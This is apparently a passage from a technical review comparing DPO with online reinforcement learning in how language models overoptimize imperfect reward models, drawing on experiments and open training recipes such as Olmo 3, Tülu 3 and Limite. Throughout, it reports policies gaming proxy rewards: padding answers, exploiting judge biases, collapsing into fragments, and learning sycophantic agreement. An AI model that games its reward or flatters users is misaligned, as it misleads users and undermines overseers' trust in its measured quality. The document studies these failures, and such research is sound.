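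Generalizing well across wordings helps only if the model has learned the right thing. If labelers reward flattery, a reward model that responds to meaning should also reward flattery in words that no labeler saw, and reinforcement learning can then find those words. A DPO policy might learn the flattering phrases in the data but miss their paraphrases. These are predictions from the paraphrase results, because that test used correct labels.

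The more accurate judge is not necessarily safer to optimize against either. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates 1% of answers, all of them bad, and ranks the rest correctly. It gets only about 2% of pairs wrong, but when used to choose the best of 25 answers, it selects an overrated one for 22% of prompts, and with 500 answers, for 99%. Swamy and colleagues found their gains with 25 summaries per prompt, which is mild optimization pressure compared with the up to 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues used.

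## Training with and without sampling: comparisons of overoptimization

A full reinforcement learning run optimizes much harder against a reward model than choosing the best of 25 summaries does. It can sample hundreds of thousands of answers, and every update changes which answers the policy gives next. DPO on a fixed dataset samples no answers during training. Reinforcement learning and DPO could therefore overoptimize to different degrees even if they learn from the same preference pairs.

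### How sampling finds a reward model's errors

In the earlier example, the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. Suppose the preference pairs now contain only A and B, and a reward model trained on them scores both correctly but extrapolates a score of 2 for C, the worst answer.

Reinforcement learning samples answers and makes those that score above the policy's average more likely. At first the average is 0.41. C scores 1.59 above it and B only 0.59, but C appears once in 100 samples, so training mostly shifts probability from A to B, and quality rises. Suppose training without a KL penalty reaches 2% A, 97% B and 1% C. The expected true reward has risen from 0.37 to 0.95, and the average score is now 0.99. B now scores only 0.01 above average, while C still scores 1.01 above. Almost all the remaining gain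 in score would come from making C more likely, so further training moves the policy toward the worst answer.

DPO on the same pairs never scores C, so C's probability can change only as a side effect of updates on A and B.

Sampling also has a benefit, because reinforcement learning would have made C less likely if the reward model had scored it correctly. Sampling helps when the reward model scores new answers correctly and hurts when it scores them too high. A score that is too low does less damage, since the policy stops giving that answer. According to Liu and colleagues, a reward model must predict existing labels well and also be reliable in the regions that optimization moves toward.

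### One loss with two sources of answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the benefit outweighs the harm. They used the IPO loss, which can train on pairs from any source. The offline runs took pairs from a fixed dataset, while the online runs sampled two answers from the current policy at each step and labeled them with a preference model.

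The design follows Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments. The four datasets were TL;DR summarization, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. For each dataset, a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabeled all the pairs. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For online training, the researchers first fitted a proxy preference model to the same pairs. The policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters. On 2,048 prompts, the gold model then compared the trained policies' answers with those of a strong fixed policy.

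In both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often. Their best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, with the larger differences on summarization and helpfulness. Tuning favored the offline policies, so it does not explain these differences. The researchers pooled offline runs with several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths, but used only one setting online.

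The proxy was a preference model that compared two answers at a time, and its judgments depended slightly on their order. During online training, the policy easily exploited this bias, so the researchers had the model judge every pair in both orders. The proxy also became less accurate on the policy's answers as training moved them away from the original data. Online training still reached a higher peak than offline training, so on these datasets the proxy must have been right about new answers often enough to make up for its mistakes.

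The two sides still differ in that the proxy takes both answers as input, so it can represent preferences that an implicit reward, which scores each answer separately, cannot. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model scoring one answer at a time would have been a tighter control.

### Why the online policies did better

Swamy and colleagues also found that sampling helps even without new human labels, and they argued that this is because judging is easier than writing. Tang and colleagues tested other explanations.

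Online training covers many more answers than a fixed dataset does. To test whether this variety explained its advantage, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. On most datasets, training on the same labeled pairs in random order did little better than training on ordinary offline data. Shuffling hurt performance only when it was heavy. The benefit apparently comes from training on labeled answers while the policy is still likely to give them. Chatbot Arena was a partial exception, since even fully shuffled pairs brought the offline policy close to the online one.

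Training on better answers didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which the finished online policy wrote both answers to each prompt and the gold model labeled them. An offline policy trained on these pairs barely improved on its starting point. IPO's theory predicts that the trained policy will improve on whichever policy wrote the data, but it assumes that the policy that wrote the data could have given any answer, and the researchers suspect that this assumption failed. The labels in such a dataset only compare strong answers with each other, so they don't show that these answers are better than the ordinary ones the policy starts out giving.

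A further test fits this reading. Pairs with one answer from the starting model and one from an early online checkpoint gave better results than pairs from an early and a late checkpoint. A large difference in quality within a pair did not help if both answers were far from what the policy would generate.

A third possibility was that offline policies produce worse answers because they are less accurate at distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones. The proxy preference models were 70 to 90% accurate on their training pairs, while the offline policies' implicit rewards peaked at about 70%. But accuracy did not predict the quality of the answers. The online policies produced better answers than the offline policies, even though their implicit rewards were right slightly less than half the time on the preference dataset. Among offline policies, accuracy correlated little with win rate,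 which agrees with what Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found for DPO.

Offline and online training use the same loss but different pairs, which may explain this result. An offline policy trains on one fixed set of pairs until it can rank them. An online policy's pairs change with every update, so it has no fixed set to learn to rank, but each update moves probability toward the better of two answers it currently gives. In the offline runs, the preferred answers in the dataset became much less likely during training, and the quality of the policies' own answers improved less directly.

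None of the policies, online or offline, ranked pairs of their own answers significantly better than chance. An optimal policy would rank them correctly if the gold preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model. These policies were probably far from optimal, so proofs that assume exact optimization predict their behavior poorly.

The researchers also replaced IPO with a loss that imitates the preferred answer in each pair. Online training stayed ahead on two of the three datasets they report, but training on the shuffled online pairs now worked about as well as online training. The timing of the pairs may therefore matter mostly for losses that also lower an answer's probability. Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters, trained with the same small proxy, still overoptimized, and the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly as the policies grew.

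### A collapse with a weak reward model

Nguyen and colleagues, summarizing earlier comparisons, write that offline methods degrade more than online ones. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in an experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They sampled summaries of about 116,000 Reddit posts from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled one pair per post. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on those pairs and used it as the proxy for reinforcement learning. An appendix adds a DPO policy of the same size. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by the gold model.

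| Training | Best during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 15.7% |
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with SignCert-PO | 62.1% | 60.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning peaked at a win rate 3.5 points above DPO's and then fell 35 points, while DPO fell 3. The difference between these declines is much larger than the variation among the three reinforcement-learning runs, whose final win rates had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The difference between the peaks is less certain because the reinforcement-learning peaks had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the DPO figure has no error bar, and picking a run's best checkpoint tends to inflate any method's result.

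The reinforcement learning in the table used a KL penalty but no special protection against reward hacking. Ono and colleagues tried six penalty weights, including zero, and kept 0.01, which gave the best gold win rate. They also swept β for DPO and report only the best setting. The table thus compares each method at a setting that a developer without a gold model might not find. DPO can also collapse when β is badly chosen, as it did in Huang and colleagues' summarization runs.

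The appendix gives neither the length of DPO training nor the KL divergence that DPO reached. Reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 steps, and its gold reward peaked at a divergence of around 100 nats. If DPO stayed much closer to its reference model, that may partly explain why its gold reward fell only slightly.

Ono and colleagues trace the collapse to the sign of each update. Their algorithm, Dr.GRPO, samples eight answers to a prompt and makes each one more or less likely depending on whether it scores above or below the group's average. If a bad summary should score a point below the average but the reward model scores it half a point above, the update makes that summary more likely instead of less likely. Averaged over training, the reward model ranked pairs of the policy's own summaries correctly only 52.9% of the time, close to chance. One summary from a collapsed policy was a series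 of fragments separated by slashes.

SignCert-PO estimates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign for each answer. It reduces the weight of answers whose sign flips easily and reverses the update for the most fragile ones. This kept the final win rate at 60.0%. In a single run without SignCert-PO, periodically retraining the reward model to suit the policy's newer answers raised the final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%. Both remedies keep the sampling, which suggests that the collapse required a bad proxy as well as sampling.

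Other runs by Ono and colleagues support the same conclusion. With the same reinforcement learning and about five times as many preference pairs, the small Pythia policy finished at 63.3%. With the original amount of data, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy rose from 27.3% to 66.9%, and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy rose from 25.2% to 63.6%. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, reinforcement learning made both Qwen policies worse, and the smaller one fell from 37.8% to 26.9%. The comparison with DPO covers only the small Pythia model on summaries. It is good evidence that performance can fall much further under online training than under DPO when the proxy is weak, but it can't show how often this happens, or which method has the higher peak when the proxy is sound.

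The choice of online algorithm also matters. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, which all score several answers per prompt, on models that handle images and text, using a reward that is easy to exploit. At 2 billion parameters, GRPO was far more robust than the other two. RLOO reached a high reward fastest at that size, but this did not make its answers better. At 8 billion, DAPO had caught up with GRPO, while RLOO remained vulnerable. The paper attributes GRPO's robustness to the way it normalizes scores within a group, which dilutes extreme rewards. Dr.GRPO subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the spread of the scores, so ordinary GRPO might have fallen less far in the summarization runs.

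### Larger models and stronger reward models

Better policies still depend on the proxy. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the true judge. For each of 120,000 prompts, they sampled several answers from the starting policy and paired the answer the judge scored highest with another chosen at random. They then ran DPO on these pairs.

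They also trained policies with their own loss, RPO, which fits the implicit rewards of four answers to numerical scores. This let them vary the source of the answers and the source of the scores separately. The table gives win rates over the starting policy, so 50% means no improvement.

| Training | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO on fixed answers, scored by the judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
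| RPO on new answers, scored by the judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RPO on new answers, scored by a learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

With the true judge, sampling new answers raised the win rate by more than eight points at both sizes. Replacing the judge with a reward model learned from the preference pairs lowered the win rate by 21 points at the smaller size and 33 at the larger. During these runs, the learned reward kept rising while the judge's score fell. DPO, trained only on the judge's choices, did much better than online training with the learned reward model.

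This contradicts the higher online peak that Tang and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues selected checkpoints by the true judge's scores on validation prompts, so the low figures don't merely reflect a decline late in training. Their offline data may have been unusually favorable, since all the answers came from the starting policy, the source that worked well in Tang and colleagues' tests. They also suspect their reward model was inadequate, and write that naively training one on the preference data is probably not enough. The experiment shows that online training can have the lower peak, even for a 70-billion-parameter policy, but a more carefully trained reward model might have changed which method peaked higher.

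Online training beat offline training by a wide margin when both used a strong reward model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real user requests and took every preference from Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model. The starting policy wrote all the answers for the offline runs before training began, while the current policy wrote new ones at every step of the online runs. GPT-4 judged the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length. The win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO, 75.2% with GRPO and 83.1% with online DPO.

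Refreshing the answers only every ten updates gave 81.6%, nearly as good as refreshing them every time. That agrees with the finding that light shuffling does no harm. Online DPO and GRPO also did similarly well on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, so the reward was unlikely to be wrong. On MATH500, online DPO scored 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%, compared with 53.7% for offline DPO. Sampling seems to have mattered more than the choice between DPO's loss and reinforcement learning.

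In the chat runs, the policies also exploited the reward model's preference for length, and their answers grew longer. Lanchantin and colleagues limited the damage by choosing checkpoints with a length-corrected reward. Online training on chat alone also cut accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, even as the AlpacaEval score rose. They do not report the same test for offline DPO on chat, so it is unclear whether sampling caused the drop. The study has no gold model or curves against KL divergence, so it is better evidence of the quality of selected checkpoints than of how far quality would eventually fall.

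Other recent work is divided. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports that online and mixed methods clearly beat offline ones on chat benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* repeated DPO on progressively improved answers and found no consistent sign of reward hacking, but it relied mainly on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, which could easily miss flattery or padding. For image generation, the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists fully offline training among the remedies for reward hacking because it avoids amplifying the problem online.

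### Online training after conservative DPO

A developer can also run DPO first and online training second. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, June 2026), a workshop paper, reports that a cautious first stage with a large β is less safe, even though the policy then enters the second stage close to the answers on which the reward model was trained.

They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each resulting policy with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward and the share of correct answers as the true reward. To measure hacking, they divided the proxy score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the second ratio from the first, and added up the positive differences over the run. The totals were 31.1,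 43.0 and 145.8, so measured hacking increased with β.

The experiment had one reported run per β and no run that skipped DPO, so it can't show whether DPO made online training more or less prone to hacking. Three results fall into perfect order by chance one time in six, a probability far above the 0.05 threshold the paper claims to meet. The weight of the KL penalty in the online stage was also proportional to β, so any effect could have come from that penalty instead of the earlier DPO training.

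The measure itself is unreliable. The difference was negative for most of the training, meaning that accuracy had risen more than the proxy score relative to their starting values. In the run with the lowest β, it reached −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula adds about 0.0000001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A later accuracy of 36% would then become a relative increase of more than 3 million. The total counts negative values as zero, so this run could have received a low hacking score just because its first measurement included no correct answers.

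Sahoo and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a large β narrows the range of answers, which pushes the policy into regions where the reward models are unreliable. Their measurements give this little support. The three DPO policies had almost identical entropy, a measure of variety, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the policy with the largest β gained entropy during online training. Its answers were also closer to the reward models' training data. Their attempted proof that a larger β lowers entropy concludes that it raises entropy. However, the three reward models' scores differed more on the answers of the high-β policies. This would be worth following up in repeated runs with the same online penalty and a starting model that had no DPO training.

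## Open training recipes: where DPO is used and where the proxy sits

In published training recipes, DPO usually comes after imitation training and before reinforcement learning. No reward model scores answers while DPO runs on a fixed dataset, but the preferred answer in each pair has already been labeled. People did the labeling in some early recipes. Most modern recipes use labels from a strong language model, as Lambert notes, and some use a rule that ignores the answers' content.

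### From human choices to an AI judge

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a recipe in which human annotators compared answers from recent versions of the model. Meta trained a separate reward model on their choices and used it to pick the best of several sampled answers for imitation training. It then ran DPO on the newest choices, with β at 0.1 and without using the reward model's scores, and went through the whole cycle six times. Meta also added an imitation term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss, to keep the preferred answers from becoming less likely, and left out formatting tokens, which appear in both answers and could cause repetitive endings.

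Slides in the RLHF Book's *from research to practice* describe Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published in 2024. GPT-4o judged the quality of answers from a pool of 22 models, and Ai2 paired the best answer to a prompt with a worse one, marking the best as preferred. Some answers came from the model that Ai2 was training, which Lambert says helps the loss work on text the policy might produce. Ai2 trained for one epoch with a length-normalized loss and β = 5, then finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

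In this recipe GPT-4o serves as the reward model, but it judges responses before training instead of during it. DPO fits GPT-4o's choices as it would fit a person's. If GPT-4o consistently favors a certain length or tone, the labels will carry that bias, and collecting more of them won't remove it. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes a similar arrangement with more than 200,000 pairs, in which a frontier language model critiqued the model's output and provided the preferred answer.

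### Ranking answers by the size of the model

Olmo 3, a family of open models that Ai2 released in 2025, has a Think version that reasons at length before answering and an Instruct version that answers directly. For the Think version's preference data, Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote one answer to each prompt, and Qwen3 0.6B, about fifty times smaller, wrote the other (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The larger model's answer always counted as the preferred one, and no judge compared the two.

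The method is based on the idea that the difference between two answers matters more than the quality of either. Training the Think model to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse, but pairing such answers with much weaker ones still improved it. One epoch of DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8% to 75.1%, but lowered its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, from 77.9% to 75.9%.

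For the Instruct version, the researchers combined about 260,000 pairs, some labeled by the size rule and others by a GPT-4.1 judge. They first compared several kinds of preference data on a 7-billion-parameter development model. AlpacaEval 2 in the table uses a language model as its judge.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 83.2 |
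| Pairs from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 35.2 | 84.5 |
| Newer judge and newer answer-writing models | 55.4 | 47.5 | 80.8 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 | 44.4 | 81.9 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 | 47.0 | 82.3 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 | 46.1 | 78.6 |
| Size rule and judge | 60.4 | 49.8 | 83.0 |

The newer judge and models raised the AlpacaEval score by 12 points over the OLMo 2 pairs but left the average unchanged, because six of the other eight scores fell. A team that tracked only an AI judge's verdicts would have seen a clear success. The answers may have become better as conversation, but the same pattern would appear if the labeling judge and the test judge had the same preferences. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the answers had all become too good to differ in useful ways, so they brought weak models back and chose the worst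 answer as the rejected one.

The size rule is a cruder proxy than a judge. It gives the wrong label whenever the small model writes the better answer. Those mistakes are mostly noise, but the rule also favors every trait that distinguishes the large model from the small one, wanted or not, including its longer answers. In a fifth of the unfiltered size-rule pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer. The figure for the GPT judge was only slightly lower, at 538 tokens. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the researchers therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The filter lowered scores on mathematics tests after DPO, but the model trained with it did better after reinforcement learning than one trained without it.

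DPO can also unintentionally teach a model to agree with users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on size-rule pairs alone produced more of it than training on GPT-judged pairs alone. As the title indicates, the pairs did not have to be about agreement. If the larger model flatters users more than the smaller one does, a rule that always prefers the larger model can teach flattery.

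### Dataset size as a stopping rule

Ai2 tuned the learning rate and the number of pairs for Olmo 3, and limited training to one epoch. With size-rule pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more pairs did not help or lowered the scores. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was still improving when the other two began to drop, so Ai2 chose a compromise between tasks.

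Each run used its pairs only once, as in the summarization experiments, so memorization is unlikely to have caused the decline, and overoptimization is a plausible cause. But the size rule can't be used to score a new answer, so the researchers could not check whether the policy was still improving by that rule while it got worse at the tasks.

Lambert writes that β controls how far DPO moves the policy, because DPO trains directly toward the optimum that β defines. But when each pair has only one label, the optimal margin between the chosen and rejected responses may be infinite. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of updates.

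### The same pairs in a 2026 model

Ai2 released its pairs, so other developers can use them without generating or judging any answers. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, November 2026) describes a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on solutions written by another model, VibeThinker-3B, then ran DPO for one epoch on mathematics pairs from Olmo 3's Think data, in 140 updates of 128 pairs each. Neither answer in a pair came from the model they were training, and every label again came from the size rule.

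Like Tülu 3, they used a length-normalized loss. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer, while this version takes their average and multiplies it by β:

score = (β / |y|) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where |y| is the number of tokens. The researchers set β to 5, which looks like a much stronger penalty than the usual 0.1. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, however, it is the same as multiplying the sum by 0.0005, so the policy has to move much further to gain a one-point lead.

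Averaging over tokens removes the advantage an answer can get in the loss just by having more tokens, but it also breaks the exact match with two-stage RLHF when answers differ in length. Suppose two answers of 100 and 200 tokens both score 0.5. Ideal RLHF would multiply their reference probabilities by the same factor. With length normalization, their total log-ratios are 10 and 20, so the factor for the longer answer is about 22,000 times as large.

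Limite's solutions did become longer, by 19 to 59% across seven mathematics tests. The table shows four of these tests. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and the token limits apply to each solution.

| Test | Mean tokens before DPO | Mean tokens after DPO | Accuracy change, limit of 61,440 | Accuracy change, limit of 126,976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 24,219 | 32,800 | +1.9 | +9.5 |
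| HMMT February 2026 | 37,825 | 44,842 | −2.3 | +7.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 39,323 | 49,517 | −4.9 | +6.6 |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 40,908 | 65,128 | −4.7 | +4.2 |

Accuracy fell on four of the seven tests with the lower limit but rose on all seven with the higher one. DPO seems to have taught the model to reason longer, which helped when the limit let it finish. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the number of solutions generated at once also differed.

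A first run of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers of at most 61,440 tokens, cut the average response length on AIME 2026 to 19,502 tokens. Accuracy with the higher token limit fell only from 91.3% to 88.5%. Two more reinforcement learning runs and two short rounds of imitation training followed. The reinforcement learning runs also based their reward on a check of the final answer, so this recipe used the crude proxy only in a short stage in the middle.

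### Recipes that keep a reward model

Some developers use DPO's loss but keep a reward model to label fresh answers. For *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of small models, the current policy wrote two answers to each prompt and a separate reward model ranked them. The developers preferred this to DPO on fixed pairs, partly because it reduced answers that never end. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop in which the reward model gives the probability that one answer wins instead of picking a winner. If that probability is 55%, the loss is lowest when the answer's implicit reward is only 0.20 higher than the other's, whereas with a single hard label the loss would keep falling as the gap grew without limit.

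Both recipes improve coverage, but like reinforcement learning, they also let the policy produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 is an intermediate case. According to Lambert, a generative reward model scored the data, and the policy then trained on it offline.

### What a team loses and gains

In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, Ettinger and colleagues found that the training reward rose higher when they trained on a single kind of task than when they mixed tasks, but benchmark results were no better. They took this as a sign that mixing tasks reduces overoptimization. They could make this comparison because they had a separate reward to track alongside the benchmark scores. During DPO on fixed pairs, a team has no such reward curve to compare with benchmarks or human ratings.

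A team that labeled its pairs with an AI judge can partly rebuild the overoptimization curve by saving several checkpoints, sampling new answers from each, and having the same judge score them. If the judge's scores rise while people's ratings fall, the policy is overoptimizing the judge. This requires extra sampling and judging, and it is impossible with the size rule, which can't score an answer that neither of the two models wrote.

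Developers can also examine a separate reward model before any policy trains on it. They can check whether padded or flattering answers raise its score, average its scores with those of other reward models, or subtract a penalty from them. DPO's implicit reward does not exist until the policy has trained, and its accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence of the quality of the policy's answers. To change how much length counted, Ettinger and colleagues built datasets with different length limits and trained policies on each.

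DPO uses much less computation than reinforcement learning. Each batch of problems in Limite's first reinforcement learning run required 5,632 sampled solutions of up to 61,440 tokens each, whereas its DPO stage needed no sampling. Full-scale reinforcement learning experiments for Olmo 3 typically used at least eight machines to generate answers for every machine that updated the model. DPO needs the reference model's probabilities for every answer in the data, but Lambert points out that developers can compute these once and store them, which halves peak memory use.

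DPO is inexpensive enough that a team can try many datasets, and the preference data in the Olmo 3 table resulted from this kind of testing. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an article on the release, describes DPO as "highly iterable, cheap, and stable". Lambert thinks the choice of data and starting model matters far more than the choice of algorithm. He also thinks that DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories can afford methods with higher peak performance.

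DPO on fixed pairs also gives the policy no score to exploit during training. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o judged a fixed pool of answers. The policy could learn GPT-4o's preferences from the resulting labels, but it could not keep testing new answers against GPT-4o. Later stages can remove this protection. After DPO, Olmo 3 went through reinforcement learning that used a language model's scores as the reward for open-ended chat, so a proxy was then scoring the policy's new answers.

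### Monitoring without a reward model

Developers mostly monitor DPO by evaluating the policy's answers. Benchmarks with checkable answers provide the strongest evidence, but only about what they test. Olmo 3's main results cover mathematics, reasoning, programming, knowledge, instruction following, chat and safety. None of these scores measures sycophantic agreement, which outside researchers later found had more than doubled.

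Answer formatting can also distort benchmark scores. A policy may seem to lose mathematical ability when it has only stopped presenting its final answer in the expected way. Prignano and colleagues therefore scored each solution under three rules. The strictest accepted only a properly formatted final answer, and the loosest accepted the right value anywhere in the text. A score that drops only under the strictest rule suggests a formatting problem. However, the loosest rule also credits solutions that mention the right value and then settle on a wrong one.

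For open-ended chat, an AI judge replaces human raters. A different judge from the one that labeled the data is a better check, but two language models can still both give higher scores to confident or neatly formatted answers. Occasional human ratings of the same answers would reveal this.

Ettinger and colleagues also read answers from candidate checkpoints, in what they call "vibe tests". When they tried different length limits for reinforcement learning, benchmark scores hardly changed, but reading the answers revealed undesirable behavior under some limits. They did not say what the behavior was, and another team could not repeat the test. Informal reading is unlikely to catch a rare failure. If 1 answer in 200 is harmful, a person who reads 100 answers has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

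Average length is easy to track and would have shown the change in Limite immediately. But it doesn't separate useful reasoning from padding, so accuracy at two limits was more informative than length or accuracy alone. An average can also hide changes that cancel out, such as longer answers to easy questions and shorter answers to hard ones.

The descriptions of the DPO stages in Olmo 3 and Limite do not mention measuring KL divergence on fresh samples, a check that requires no judge. A sudden rise in the divergence is a sign of drift that doesn't show up in the DPO loss. But a harmful change may raise the divergence only slightly. If a policy's chance of agreeing with a false claim rises from 20% to 45% and nothing else about its answers changes, the KL divergence is only 0.16 nats on prompts with a false claim and zero on other prompts.

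Comparing early checkpoints, or runs on different amounts of data, can show where quality starts to fall. That point differs between tasks, as it did for Olmo 3, so performance on an unmeasured task may already have peaked. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also tends to inflate the chosen checkpoint's benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues used IFEval during development and held out IFBench, another instruction-following test. DPO slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter Think model's IFEval score and also lowered its IFBench score, from 30.0 to 28.3, so the loss was probably not specific to IFEval. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to 88.2 on IFEval and 41.6 on IFBench.
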